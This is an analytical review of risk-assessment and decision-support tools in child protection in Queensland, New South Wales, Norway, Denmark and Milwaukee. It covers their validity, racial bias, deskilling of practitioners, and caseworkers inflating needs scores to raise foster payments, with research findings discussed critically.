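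The usual alternative to an actuarial tool is a consensus tool, built from professional opinion and theory. Baird and Wagner (2000) found actuarial tools more accurate and reliable. As Jenkins and Tilbury note, such comparisons show only that actuarial tools better predict further contact with the agency, which researchers use as a stand-in for maltreatment. Contact is an imperfect measure because agencies never hear about some abuse and investigate some families who have done nothing wrong.

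Johnson and Scharenbroch tested Queensland's family risk evaluation in 2012. De Bortoli and colleagues describe the results as reasonably good for three outcomes: new investigations, findings that a child had been harmed, and removals from home. The study also identified weak items. A revised form replaced some of them with more predictive ones, changed the points and reduced the risk levels from four to three. This is an advantage of scoring, because an agency can't easily identify which parts of a social worker's intuition to replace.

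De Bortoli and colleagues got a much poorer result when they applied the older form to 298 court cases in Victoria. They tested whether it could distinguish children whom the court removed from children it left at home under supervision. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the abuse scale scored 0.595 and their own 22-item instrument scored about 0.8. The comparison put the Queensland form at a disadvantage because its designers meant it to predict future harm, not a magistrate's decision, and because every family in the sample was already in serious enough trouble to be in court.

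A validation study can show that a completed form contains useful information. It can't show whether anyone uses the information to make a decision.

### "Just another form to fill in"

For their ethnography *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys studied how practitioners in Queensland's child protection department used four of the Structured Decision Making tools in everyday work, from the first report to the end of the investigation. They found that staff were not using the tools as the designers had intended.

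Gillingham (2009) reported that practitioners did not use the family risk evaluation to help them decide and regarded it as "just another form to fill in". De Bortoli and colleagues summarise the objections. Staff thought the form overestimated risk, focused too much on a family's history, ignored culture and left them too little flexibility. The first two complaints are understandable given the Adelaide example, in which three of the five abuse points come from past events.

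Gillingham also inferred from how staff worked that the tool had failed to direct help to the children who most needed it. If staff didn't use the scores, the scores can't have improved their choices, but finding out which children most needed help would have required following the children over time.

Figures from a decade later fit this observation. Jenkins and Tilbury obtained records for 17,851 children the department investigated in 2018. Practitioners had to complete the risk evaluation but did not have to follow its result.

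| Queensland, 2018 | Children | Practitioner opened a case |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high (intervention recommended) | 7,174 | 38% |
| Rated low or moderate (closure recommended) | 10,677 | 6% |

Practitioners departed from the tool's recommendation for 28 per cent of the children, and nearly nine times out of ten they did so by closing a case that the tool recommended keeping open. The tool recommended intervention for 40 per cent of the children, but the department opened cases for only 19 per cent. Staff therefore needed another way to choose among the families that the tool rated high.

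Practitioners may still have been using the tool to rule families out. Intervention was about seven times as likely when the rating was high, and Jenkins and Tilbury describe a high rating as usually necessary for intervention but not sufficient. But practitioners could have produced the same pattern without considering the score, because their decisions depended on many of the same facts, such as drug use and earlier investigations. Some items also required judgement, so a practitioner who had already decided to close a case could have answered the doubtful ones to fit that decision. Records of the final scores and decisions can't show which explanation is right, but an observer in the office can at least see whether the score or the decision came first.

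Consistency is one of the main reasons for having a shared tool, but the figures also show that two families with the same high rating could easily receive different responses. The decisions weren't necessarily arbitrary, because the practitioners may have had good reasons that the form didn't capture. A proper test would give the same case to several practitioners, with and without the tool, and compare both their answers on the form and their decisions.

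For *Decision Making in Child and Family Welfare*, Gillingham, Harnett and colleagues (2017) interviewed 30 frontline practitioners in three non-government agencies in Queensland that worked with children and families. The practitioners used a range of tools and frameworks and found them supportive. The comparison with the department is loose, because these agencies offered help and did not have to decide whether to intervene in a family against its wishes. Still, it suggests that the objections were to this form, or to how the department used it, rather than to structured tools in general.

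### Whether the tools held back new practitioners

Gillingham and Humphreys also concluded that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. Gillingham developed the point in *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), asking in the subtitle whether the department was "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes".

The argument resembles Bainbridge's point that people acquire working knowledge by using it. A newcomer who has to decide unaided whether a family needs help must work out which facts matter, how they are connected and what might happen next. With a scored form, the newcomer can reach a risk level without explaining why the family is in difficulty. On the South Australian form, a mother who recovered from depression years ago and a mother who can't get out of bed today receive the same point for mental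 health. Someone who learned the job from the form might be slow to see how different those two homes are for a child.

Gillingham's evidence came from watching and listening to practitioners. Senior staff worried that less experienced colleagues were becoming dependent on the tools. They were well placed to notice this, since they supervised the newcomers and had learned the work without the tools. But experienced people in many occupations think their successors are less capable, and these newcomers may have struggled for other reasons, such as high staff turnover and too little supervision. The research did not measure anyone's skill, which would have required comparing the unaided judgement of practitioners trained with the tools with that of similar practitioners trained without them.

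The two main findings are also in some tension, because a form that nobody used to make decisions could hardly have weakened anyone's ability to make them. Both could be true if experienced practitioners decided for themselves and filled in the form afterwards, while newcomers relied on it. The form could also have done harm indirectly, by taking up time or by leading managers to think that inexperienced staff needed less teaching.

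Gillingham concluded, more cautiously than the subtitle, that using the tools "may impair professional development" and that much depends on how an organisation regards them in relation to practitioners' expertise. Newcomers might learn something from the form if a supervisor asked them to assess a family first and then explain any disagreement with the score, much as Green suggests for algorithms. Practitioners in the 2009 study preferred to put the effort into higher education instead.

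### A measured loss of skill in endoscopy

Skill is easier to measure in doctors who perform colonoscopies. They look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and hospitals routinely record the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) used this measure at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

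After the software was introduced, doctors used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall that was unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggested that regular use of the software had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

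The design was observational, so something else might have changed at the same time. The centres did become busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. With the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was also below the earlier unaided rate. Lost skill alone does not easily explain this, because trials have generally found that such software raises detection. A change in workload or in the mix of patients would help explain both falls.

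Even if the doctors lost some skill, their loss differed from the one Gillingham described. They were experts who may have become less vigilant within three months, while Gillingham was concerned about beginners who might never become experts. Social workers also seldom learn whether they were right. An endoscopist can discover a missed growth at a later examination, but a practitioner who closes a case may hear nothing more about the family, with or without a tool. The endoscopy study makes it more plausible that a tool can affect unaided performance, but it does not estimate how much skill social workers lose.

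### Why Queensland withdrew the risk evaluation

Queensland Child Safety dropped the family risk evaluation in August 2022. Its list of practice manual changes dated 5 August records the deletion of the page on completing the evaluation (Queensland Child Safety, 2022). A new version of its *Structured Decision Making* policy took effect three days later. The policy's list of forms omitted the risk evaluation but kept the tools for screening, response priority, safety, and strengths and needs.

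The reason appears to have been racial bias. In *Queensland Child Safety Department Ditches 'Racially Biased' Screening Tool*, the journalist Jorge Branco reported that the department acted after preliminary findings from a Queensland expert, who had compared the tool's accuracy for Indigenous and non-Indigenous children. Jenkins and Tilbury's published study, which the department supported, makes the same comparison. Branco wrote that the department had abandoned the whole Structured Decision Making model, but the policy shows that most of it remained.

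Although the form had no question about race, 21 of its 28 items applied more often to Indigenous children, and each of these was more closely associated with being Indigenous than with being investigated again within a year. The number of earlier investigations had the strongest association with being Indigenous. Australian governments removed many Indigenous children from their families during the twentieth century, and Indigenous families still come to the attention of child protection agencies far more often than others. Because the score counts earlier investigations, it partly reflects this history, which then influences the next decision.

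| Queensland, 2018 | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high, among children not investigated again | 49% | 32% |
| Rated low or moderate, among children investigated again | 39% | 59% |
| Investigated again, among children rated high | 33% | 25% |
| Investigated again, among children rated low or moderate | 23% | 18% |

Jenkins and Tilbury based their conclusion on the first two rows. Among children whom the agency did not investigate again, the tool had recommended intervention for about half of the Indigenous children and a third of the others. Its mistakes therefore tended to draw Indigenous families further into the system, while it more often missed non-Indigenous children whom the agency did investigate again.

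But the last two rows, calculated from the study's counts, show that Indigenous children with a high rating were more likely to be investigated again than non-Indigenous children with the same rating. On this measure, the tool did not exaggerate their risk. In earlier American studies, people connected with the developer had compared children in this way and judged the tool fair. Jenkins and Tilbury reject the method when one group is investigated again more often overall, as Indigenous children were. In that situation, an imperfect tool can't equalise all of these rates, so someone has to decide which errors matter most. Jenkins and Tilbury's choice is reasonable, given the harm an unnecessary intervention can do to a family. It is even more reasonable if neighbours, schools and police report Indigenous families more readily, because later investigations would then be a biased measure of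 harm.

Human review did not correct the imbalance, although the department had told practitioners to apply a "cultural lens" to every tool. When the tool recommended intervention, practitioners opened a case for 37 per cent of Indigenous children and 39 per cent of others, a difference small enough to be chance. When it recommended closure, they overruled it for 6.3 per cent of Indigenous children and 5.2 per cent of others. Practitioners could see the risk rating but not the statistical associations behind it, so they could not tell how far to adjust it, or for which families.

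Queensland has since reduced its use of the tools further. The policy that Queensland Child Safety approved in October 2024, which took effect in April 2025, keeps only the safety assessment and the two assessments of strengths and needs. For judging future risk, staff have a long practice guide, Queensland Government's *Assess harm and risk of harm*. It cautions that risk factors don't necessarily lead to abuse, and tells staff to verify anything they believe is protecting a child before giving it weight.

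New South Wales made a similar change in September 2024, which the NSW Department of Communities and Justice describes in *Changes to assessing risk in child protection* (2024). Caseworkers there now answer 13 questions that carry no points and produce no risk level, then decide whether the child needs care and protection. The department promised them extra training and supervision in professional judgement, and it is working with Aboriginal organisations on a permanent replacement.

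Some other agencies, including North Carolina's, have kept the scored tool, while others have replaced such checklists with predictive risk models. In 2022, Oregon instead replaced a predictive algorithm with Structured Decision Making amid concerns about racial bias, PBS reported in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*.

It is not clear that either Australian state now makes fairer decisions. Practitioners working without a score can be prejudiced too, which is partly why supporters of the scored tool had recommended it. Jenkins and Tilbury found no study that directly compared bias in decisions made with and without a score, and they could not make the comparison themselves because every child in their sample had a score.

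## Assessment templates in Norway and Denmark

Many Norwegian child welfare offices use an assessment template. Unlike the form that practitioners in Queensland objected to, the template does not give families a score, so it ought to leave more room for judgement. Denmark has added procedural rules to its child welfare law, with a shared computer system to support them. Research from the two countries helps test the common claim that standardisation ends professional discretion.

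### The Kvello framework

The psychologist Øyvind Kvello developed the Kvello Assessment Framework to make investigations more systematic and less dependent on who carried them out. The doctoral thesis *Standardised practice in Norwegian child welfare services* (Sletten, 2021) reports that 58 per cent of local services had adopted the framework in some form. Norway had no agreed national standard at the time. Most of the measures these services provide are voluntary (72 per cent in 2019), so an investigator needs to find out what would help a family as well as how much danger the child is in.

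Practitioners talk to the child and the parents, contact people such as teachers and doctors, and watch parents and child together. They record what they learn in an electronic form with boxes for the family's living situation, the health of parents and child, the child's development and opinions, and how the parents cope and interact with the child. Another box covers mentalisation, which here means a parent's ability to understand what the child is thinking and feeling. Kvello recommends a structured interview to assess it, but the framework does not include training in that method.

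The form also has a checklist of 32 detailed risk factors and ten broader protective factors. Practitioners consider how many risk factors are present and how intense they are, then judge whether the combination puts the child at risk. The items carry no points and no total triggers a recommendation, so a single tick can't raise a family's risk level the way the mother's old arrest did on South Australia's form.

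The framework gives practitioners this freedom but little help in weighing what they find. It has a textbook and some help texts but no manual. Two practitioners could tick the same eight risk factors and disagree about whether the child was safe, and nothing in the framework would resolve the disagreement. The framework is also harder to validate than a scored checklist because it produces no prediction of its own.

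Kvello warned against "just ticking off" the factors and told practitioners to cover only the areas relevant to the case. Offices did not always follow this advice.

### A year in two offices

Marina Sletten observed the framework in everyday use at two offices between April 2017 and March 2018. Office A had used it for about a decade, and Office B had only recently started. She spent around 50 days at the offices, sitting in on meetings and talking to staff as they worked, and published three articles from the project.

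Sletten and Bjørkquist based *Professionals' tinkering with standardised tools* on the observations and 33 interviews. Their 49 participants included managers and some staff who used a parenting programme instead of the Kvello framework. Sletten and Ellingsen (2020) analysed interviews with 31 frontline staff. Sletten's *Proceduralisation of decision-making processes* (2022) focused on 32 staff who used the Kvello framework and on 15 of Office A's investigation reports. The three articles largely agree, but this isn't independent confirmation because they all describe the same two offices.

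Staff followed the template most closely when deciding what to look for. They ticked risk and protective factors in 14 of the 15 reports. In one meeting, a caseworker read out a new referral while a colleague took notes. The colleague, who did not have the list in front of her, then said she had written down all the risk factors. Staff had pinned copies of the list to their office noticeboards and, when the framework was new, had also put them up in the toilet.

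Assessing parents' mentalisation had become a similar habit. One caseworker asked a mother to describe her toddler in three to five words and was dissatisfied with the answer. The caseworker recognised that the meeting might be stressful and that culture might explain some of the mother's behaviour, but still treated the poor description as evidence about her mentalisation. Parents did not always know they were being assessed this way. A mother who thinks she is making conversation has no reason to explain that she finds the question odd or could answer it better in another language.

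An impression could also look like a fact once it was entered in the form. Sletten watched three practitioners complete a form together. They recorded the type and size of the family's home, although one of them wondered whether all this was necessary. When another asked what the atmosphere had been like, the practitioner who had visited replied, "That's speculation". She described the children's room, adding that this was speculation too, and a colleague typed the description into the form without marking it as anyone's interpretation. The practitioner who had visited also said she had felt concerned about the child, but she did not say why, and her colleagues did not ask. Her worry may have been the most useful thing she brought back from the visit, or it may have been prejudice, and nobody could tell which without hearing her reason.

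The finished reports had similar gaps. In one, the practitioner concluded that a child had special needs without saying what they were or discussing the school's statement that the child had none. Other reports described a problem at length without assessing it, or introduced new information in the conclusion.

Sletten argues that the framework led to these gaps, but her evidence is weak. She had no reports from before the framework or from an office without it, and she gained access to the 15 reports only after the fieldwork, too late to ask the writers about them. People who decide partly by intuition leave gaps in their reasons with or without a template. It is safer to conclude that the framework did not solve a problem it was supposed to address.

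### Shortcuts with the manager's approval

Staff also changed the template or ignored it. They asked a few of the mentalisation questions instead of conducting the whole interview. They put information in the wrong boxes, sometimes because they wanted to keep a family's story together. Several disagreed with some items, doubting that divorced parents were necessarily a risk to a child and finding "a bad neighbourhood" too vague to assess.

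Managers often supported practitioners who departed from the framework. Staff had found that it made investigations wider than the Child Welfare Act intended and reports too long. Office A therefore introduced a "speedy investigation" for simpler cases and wrote a local guide to the areas to cover in each kind of case. Some practitioners left out areas that the guide required, and managers approved their reports anyway. One manager told Sletten and Bjørkquist that members of the team used the framework very differently and "must be their own master".

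In England, social workers had to hide their workarounds from inspectors. Office A's managers could openly allow workarounds because the Norwegian government did not prescribe the framework, so they were free to adapt it. Kvello, the framework's author, had already advised covering only what was relevant, so some of the effort spent on workarounds went into avoiding a requirement that Kvello had never set. English staff had also misread their core assessment form as requiring them to cover everything.

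When managers let each practitioner decide which parts of the template matter, families can't count on receiving the same kind of investigation, and consistency was one of the reasons for having a template.

### Help in making a case

Many staff liked the framework. They said it kept them focused, gave them a shared vocabulary and made it easier to explain their concerns to parents and other professionals. Lawyers had begun to ask specifically about the risk and protective factors in the staff's reports. The form also prompted staff to record what children said about their lives. When a child's account conflicted with the parents', staff gave the child's more weight in some reports.

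One practitioner described writing a report, realising that there were nine risk factors, and becoming "more aware of how serious the situation is". The checklist may have brought together facts that she had been considering one at a time. But she was also treating the count as a score, although the checklist has no scoring system. Counting gives every factor the same weight, and no study of past cases had established how serious a count of nine was. Because the checklist has 32 risk factors and ten protective ones, a practitioner who counts ticks will also tend to find more risk factors than protective ones.

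A list of recognised factors can make a decision look better supported without improving the reasoning behind it. The European Court of Human Rights and Norway's Supreme Court had criticised Norwegian child welfare services for failing to set out clear arguments and weigh conflicting views. A completed Kvello form shows a court which topics the practitioner covered, but it meets the criticism only if the practitioner also explains why, for example, a parent's illness is harming this child. A supervisor in Office A said that several staff struggled to do that. Another supervisor complained that the work looked "more like an assembly line" because some caseworkers simply listed the factors.

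Sletten's thesis similarly summarises the interviews with Ellingsen, saying that the tools increased practitioners' competence but that a rule-following approach made reflection harder and could lead to injustice for families. The interviews are good evidence that staff felt more competent. The research in the three articles did not follow the children to find out whether staff also made better decisions.

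### Danish caseworkers, twenty years apart

Danish researchers have a comparison over time, which the Norwegian studies lack. In 2002, Tine Egelund and Signe Andrén Thomsen published *Tærskler for anbringelse* ("Thresholds for placement"), a study of how caseworkers reasoned about vignettes, which are invented but realistic cases. They found that a child's treatment could depend on the municipality and the individual caseworker. When earlier help had not worked as expected, caseworkers tended to think almost automatically of placing the child away from home.

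According to an essay by Møller, *Det faglige skøn i et magtperspektiv* ("Professional discretion from the perspective of power"), the 2002 study also found that caseworkers' judgements were partly arbitrary and unsystematic and made little use of professional knowledge. National auditors and the appeals board criticised the services too. Over the following years, Denmark introduced new requirements for process and documentation, supported by DUBU, a shared IT system. There was also a strong movement for evidence-based practice. Reformers wanted to replace what they called "privately practising" professionals, who relied on unspoken knowledge, with professionals who could explain their reasoning and its basis.

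Tea Torbenfeldt Bengtsson, Møller and two colleagues have since repeated the vignette study. In preliminary results from 2024, caseworkers worked more systematically and collectively than those in the original study. They challenged one another's reasoning more and drew more directly on theory, research and relevant experience. The increase in debate suggests that two decades of rules have not made Danish casework mechanical.

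The comparison can't show that the rules or the IT system caused the improvement, because the evidence movement changed what the profession expected of its members over the same period. Møller thinks strong professional communities are among the best ways to improve judgement, but warns that high staff turnover makes them hard to build. The preliminary results also concern how caseworkers reason, not whether two municipalities would now reach the same decision about the same child. Differences between municipalities were among the most troubling findings in 2002.

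The Danish results look more encouraging than Sletten's, but the methods may explain some of the difference. Sletten watched staff handle real cases on ordinary working days, when colleagues often accepted a conclusion without asking for the reasoning. The Danish caseworkers were discussing a vignette and knew that their reasoning was being studied.

### Does standardisation end discretion?

The claim that decision-support tools reduce discretion is strongest for digital systems. In *Caseworkers on the digital streets*, Kvakic and Larsson discuss a 2002 thesis by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis. Bovens and Zouridis argued, using examples such as student grants and traffic fines, that officials who used to decide cases face to face first become people who fill in screens, and that software eventually decides without them. Aurélien Buffat (2015) called this the curtailment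 thesis and contrasted it with an enablement thesis, which holds that technology is only one influence on discretion and can give officials and citizens new resources.

The Kvello framework, however, supports Evans and Harris's suggestion that rules can also create discretion. Before an office adopted it, nobody had to decide whether a street was a bad neighbourhood or whether a divorce should be listed as a risk. Ponnert and Svensson (2016), in *Standardisation*, similarly expect the result to range from skilled use of manuals to purely mechanical work, depending on the organisation and the individual. Sletten's thesis cites the Danish researcher Matilde Høybye-Mortensen (2015) for the finding that professionals' responses depend on the tool and its context.

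Sletten uses the philosopher Anders Molander's distinction between two meanings of discretion: the space in which a professional may choose, and the reasoning by which the professional chooses. The space remained large in the Norwegian offices, where managers let practitioners decide what to investigate, which factors applied and what to recommend. The practitioners' reasoning changed more. They looked for risk and mentalisation because the framework had taught them to, and they wrote down less of what did not fit those terms.

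The evidence therefore supports Evans and Harris on the central decisions in child protection, such as whether a child is at risk and what would help. The curtailment thesis fits the earlier steps of gathering and recording information better. There, a mandatory checklist influenced what staff noticed and a box influenced how they described it, although they could still write outside the boxes. The compulsory items and ready-made vocabulary narrowed their work most, while the open text and the absence of fixed weights left their judgement largely intact.

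Evidence from social assistance gives some support for enablement. In five Swedish municipalities that had automated part of this work, *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism* found that automation could give caseworkers more time to meet clients, and that caseworkers experienced their use of discretion as more secure. The evidence comes from interviews and policy documents, so it can't show how many hours caseworkers gained. Social assistance is also easier to automate than child protection, because much of the decision depends on income and other facts that a computer can check against a rule.

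The wording of the law matters as much as the software. According to *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, the Danish government planned to standardise laws to limit or remove discretion where possible, so that authorities could automate more casework. That could work for a benefit with a fixed income limit. Norwegian child welfare law, however, makes the best interests of the child paramount, and practitioners still have to decide what those interests are after completing a template.

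## A US child-welfare agency where scores also set payments and services

Saxena did doctoral research at an agency in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, where practitioners, unlike Norwegian staff using the Kvello framework, had to score the needs of each foster child. The scores determined how much the state paid the child's foster parents, and staff often changed the scores to change the payment.

The agency, a non-profit then called SaintA, served about 900 families and 1,300 children under contract to Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families. State investigators looked into allegations and referred confirmed cases of abuse or neglect to the agency. Its staff then arranged foster homes, therapy and parenting classes, and advised the courts, which decided whether a child could go home.

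*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) examined how each of four tools affected practitioners' discretion, using eight months of fieldwork with 55 observed meetings and 20 interviews. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) examined the effects on the agency as a whole, using two years of fieldwork with 80 meetings and 20 interviews. The interviewees' job titles and years of experience are identical in the two papers, so they are almost certainly the same 20 people. The later paper therefore does not independently confirm the earlier one.

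### Four tools

| Tool | Who fills it in | What comes out | What the agency does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) | A caseworker, mostly from what foster parents say | Recommended services, a level of foster home and a payment rate | Refers the child to services, looks for a home and pays the foster parents with state money |
| Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool | The child's team, for foster children over ten | A list of warning signs | Refers the child to a specialist team if there are enough signs |
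| Legal Permanency Status Tool | The child's team, led by a consultant | A rating of the current home as good, fair or poor, and a list of obstacles to a permanent one | Tracks progress towards a permanent home |
| Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) | The child's team, in discussion | Scores in seven areas, with no total | Plans help for the family and watches for changes |

The state required all of these except 7ei, which the agency developed itself. Saxena and Guha call them algorithms, but most interviewees did not think of CANS or 7ei that way until the interviewer asked about the automated parts. Their view was reasonable for 7ei, which is mainly a guide for a discussion.

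The trafficking tool left staff the least room for judgement. They had to refer any child with one serious warning sign, or three milder ones, to the specialist team, which then took over the case. Signs included unexplained money or clothes and reluctance to talk about an older partner. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees said the tool had made caseworkers more alert to trafficking. But one case manager had a teenager on her caseload with a long-term boyfriend, and colleagues looking at the tool wondered whether he was a pimp. The case manager thought the girl was safer with someone she already trusted. The specialists also received so many referrals that they had less time for the children who needed them.

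### How a needs assessment became a pay scale

CANS has 104 items in eight areas of a child's life. Its designers wanted caseworkers to record a child's needs in a form that therapists, lawyers and carers could all follow, so that they could plan the child's care together. In Wisconsin the scores also produce a recommended level of foster home, from 1 to 5, and a payment. Foster parents at higher levels have more training and receive more money. Caseworkers complete the assessment within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, then every six months.

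It makes sense to pay foster parents more for a child with greater needs, because they may spend hours driving to therapy and managing outbursts. A standard assessment also ought to be fairer than leaving each foster parent to negotiate. Policymakers expected to save money over time, because good care would reduce children's needs and therefore the payments. But this meant that foster parents were paid less when their care helped a child improve.

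The foster parents also supplied most of the answers. Caseworkers were supposed to talk to teachers and other people who knew the child, but a proper assessment could take hours and they rarely had time. When the resulting payment seemed too low, a caseworker could raise the scores. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees acknowledged that this happened, though at least four of them did not use CANS in their daily work and so were describing what colleagues did.

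Staff gave Saxena and Guha several reasons. The basic rate was low and good foster homes were scarce. If foster parents quit because they could not afford to continue, the child would have to move again, and repeated moves seriously harm children. Some foster parents also treated the payment for their previous child as their standard rate. One supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next, regardless of that child's needs.

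Staff also changed scores because the assessment covers only the past 30 days. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. Staff raised the scores in advance. The higher scores did not accurately describe the past month, but they were probably a better guide to the help the family was about to need.

Staff also adjusted scores to fit the homes available. When CANS recommended a residential centre but none had a place, they changed the answers so that it would recommend a group home or foster home, even if that home was poorly equipped for the child.

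Saxena and colleagues learned that caseworkers could legitimately get foster parents more money by requesting an exceptional rate for things like transport and school activities, but this took extra time and needed a supervisor's approval. One supervisor said that staff were unlikely to think of it until they were submitting the assessment, with the deadline a day away. Finishing assessments on time counted towards caseworkers' annual performance reviews, so, as in England, they had a reason to put the deadline before the quality of the assessment.

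Eight interviewees saw nothing unethical or unsound in the resulting decisions. The programme director said that staff had to interpret and bend all policy to make it work for people, which is close to Lipsky's account of front-line officials. Some of the changes probably helped children by keeping them in a stable home, but the changes were unfair to foster parents who did not press for more. A supervisor complained that some of the most committed foster parents received half as much as others who made no effort.

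### What the changed scores do to the data

In an invented example, the state pays foster parents $500 a month plus $100 for every point a child scores. A girl scores 10, so her foster mother receives $1,500. Six months later, therapy and patient care have helped her, and an accurate score would be 6. The payment would fall to $1,100, which the foster mother says is too little to live on, so the caseworker leaves the score at 10.

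The girl keeps her home, but her record now makes it look as if six months of therapy and care achieved nothing, and the assessment still recommends therapy. This was also a problem in Milwaukee, where twelve interviewees said that exaggerated scores led to services children didn't need. One case manager described a child who, when their therapist asked why they were so sad, replied, "I'm not sad."

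The agency also used changes in the scores to judge whether children's mental health was improving, and these judgements affected where children lived. A clinical therapist pointed out that even a score given honestly could mislead. Children often behave worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to deal with painful experiences.

Distorted CANS scores could also affect new children if the state used them to train a model that predicts the level of care a child will need. With past scores treated as the correct answers, the model would learn to predict greater needs for children whose foster parents bargained harder. More records would not solve the problem, because the errors mostly run in the same direction and do not cancel out. A routine test would not reveal it either, because it would compare the model's predictions with other scores that caseworkers had changed in the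 same way.

Saxena and Guha give no example of a model trained on this agency's changed scores, so this danger remains hypothetical. They report that the agency had to enter its data in a central state system but could not download the data to study its own practice, which made errors harder to find.

Scores can also be unreliable when no payment depends on them. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, which more than 30 American states have adopted and developers have since built into more complex algorithms. Caseworkers' scores did not match their own notes about the families. According to Saxena and Guha, two of the model's strongest predictors were the parents' cooperation with the agency and the stress of looking after the child. Caseworkers scored both without input from the parents, so a low score for cooperation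 might reflect a clumsy first visit.

### Workload, new staff and turnover

Neither study timed how long staff spent on the tools. Interviewees said CANS made them feel like data collectors for decisions they did not control, and correcting its results added to their work. Agency staff estimated that they spent about half their time on documentation, but this included case notes and court papers, which they would have had to write anyway.

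Saxena and Guha cite research suggesting that new caseworkers take about two years to learn the job, and most case managers left before then. Fourteen interviewees worried that the tools would become a safe default, because questioning a result meant more work. The programme director said recent graduates were "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day".

Ten interviewees also said that newcomers learned from colleagues how to manipulate CANS. So some of what they learned on the job was how to get a particular payment without attracting attention, which did not make them better at understanding children. But as in Queensland, the researchers did not measure anyone's skill.

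Saxena and Guha argue that risk assessments have made turnover worse. They base this on earlier literature and have no figures on how many people left the agency before and after it adopted CANS. They chose more experienced staff to interview, so only two interviewees were case managers, and they did not interview people who had quit. Frustration with the tools may have driven some people out, but heavy caseloads and poor supervision could also explain the departures.

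### The tool that staff preferred

The agency's leaders were concerned that only some teams were practising trauma-informed care, an approach that considers what has happened to a child before deciding how to respond to the child's behaviour. They developed 7ei to bring this approach into every case. At each meeting the team discusses and scores seven areas, including the harm the child has experienced, what triggers severe distress, the child's relationships and how well carers understand the behaviour. If scores in one area decline over several meetings, a clinical supervisor helps the team plan a response.

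Leaders refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate a single number. Separate scores also let the team concentrate on the areas that mattered most for a particular child. Of the 20 people Saxena and colleagues interviewed, 17 said that 7ei helped develop professional expertise. New caseworkers could listen to experienced colleagues reason through a case, which they could not do while filling in a form alone.

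Besides introducing a new form, the agency paid for continuing training, a clinical supervisor, a specialist in supporting carers and advice from a national expert on childhood trauma. Planning meetings lasted 90 minutes and later consultations an hour. One person on each team learned the scoring rules so the others could concentrate on the discussion. Even with this support, 11 interviewees said that 7ei added to an already heavy workload. The studies do not report the programme's cost.

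Saxena and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found more stable foster placements and better progress towards permanent homes among teams using 7ei. Staff often mentioned the study as proof that their approach worked, although the programme director was the only interviewee who could find a copy. The teams in the study had also adopted the wider approach to trauma, so the results do not show what the tool contributed. An agency that bought the scoring sheet without the training and meetings might see no benefit.

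### Work that the scores do not record

*Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) analysed 9,719 case notes on 310 families from the same agency to find out what else caseworkers did. Most of the notes came from a team that helped parents get their children back. A computer program grouped words that tended to appear together, such as "medication", "schedule" and "appointment". Three researchers read the most typical notes for each group and agreed on labels, which they checked with caseworkers. This produced 17 topics.

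Several topics concerned easily overlooked practical work. Birth parents usually keep the right to consent to medical treatment while their child is in foster care, so if the child needs dental treatment, a caseworker may have to find the mother, explain the problem, get her consent and take the child to the appointment. Staff also checked that foster parents were giving medicines on time, drove children to visits and went to court with parents who found the process confusing. During the pandemic they taught families to use video calls.

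A child's return home may depend on this work, but a score for the child's needs does not show whether anyone has done it. The job descriptions at two agencies in the region did not set it out. It did not come up in the 2021 ethnography either, which is unsurprising because Saxena had observed meetings and asked mainly about the tools.

The analysis shows what staff wrote about, which is not necessarily what took most of their time. The researchers also used the number of contacts as a measure of need, classing families with more than 40 as high need. But one of the 17 topics was repeated attempts to reach parents, so some families may have had many entries because they did not answer the phone. The researchers also tried to measure power from the verbs in the notes. This method counts a child who demands juice as having power over the mother, and by it caseworkers appeared to have less power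 than anyone else. That is weak evidence of who holds real power, since caseworkers' recommendations help a court decide whether a child goes home. The researchers caution that the method cannot detect deeper inequalities.

Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, advise against training predictive models on caseworkers' notes instead of the scores, because the notes contain caseworkers' biases and leave out the parents' own accounts. A family's risks also change during a case, and the child-welfare system itself creates some of them, for example when caseworkers watch parents too closely. A score from any single date would miss much of this.

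### The tool or the payment rule

The systematic exaggeration appeared in CANS, where higher scores brought more money. The agency's other tools help to separate the effects of CANS from those of the payment attached to it. Nobody's income depended on the Legal Permanency Status Tool, and staff treated this compulsory form as a formality. They left it until near the end of 35 of the 40 consultations that Saxena observed for the 2021 paper, and one supervisor let the consultants score it however they liked. Staff disliked the compulsory referrals that followed from the trafficking tool, but the studies do not report anyone falsifying the answers.

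An earlier study of CANS, which Saxena and colleagues discuss in the 2022 paper, offers similar evidence. Clinicians recorded more needs than caseworkers did. Clinicians earned money by treating the needs they found, while caseworkers had to find a service and arrange an appointment for each one. The difference may partly reflect clinicians' medical training, but it suggests that the same items can produce different scores depending on what the person filling them in stands to gain or lose.

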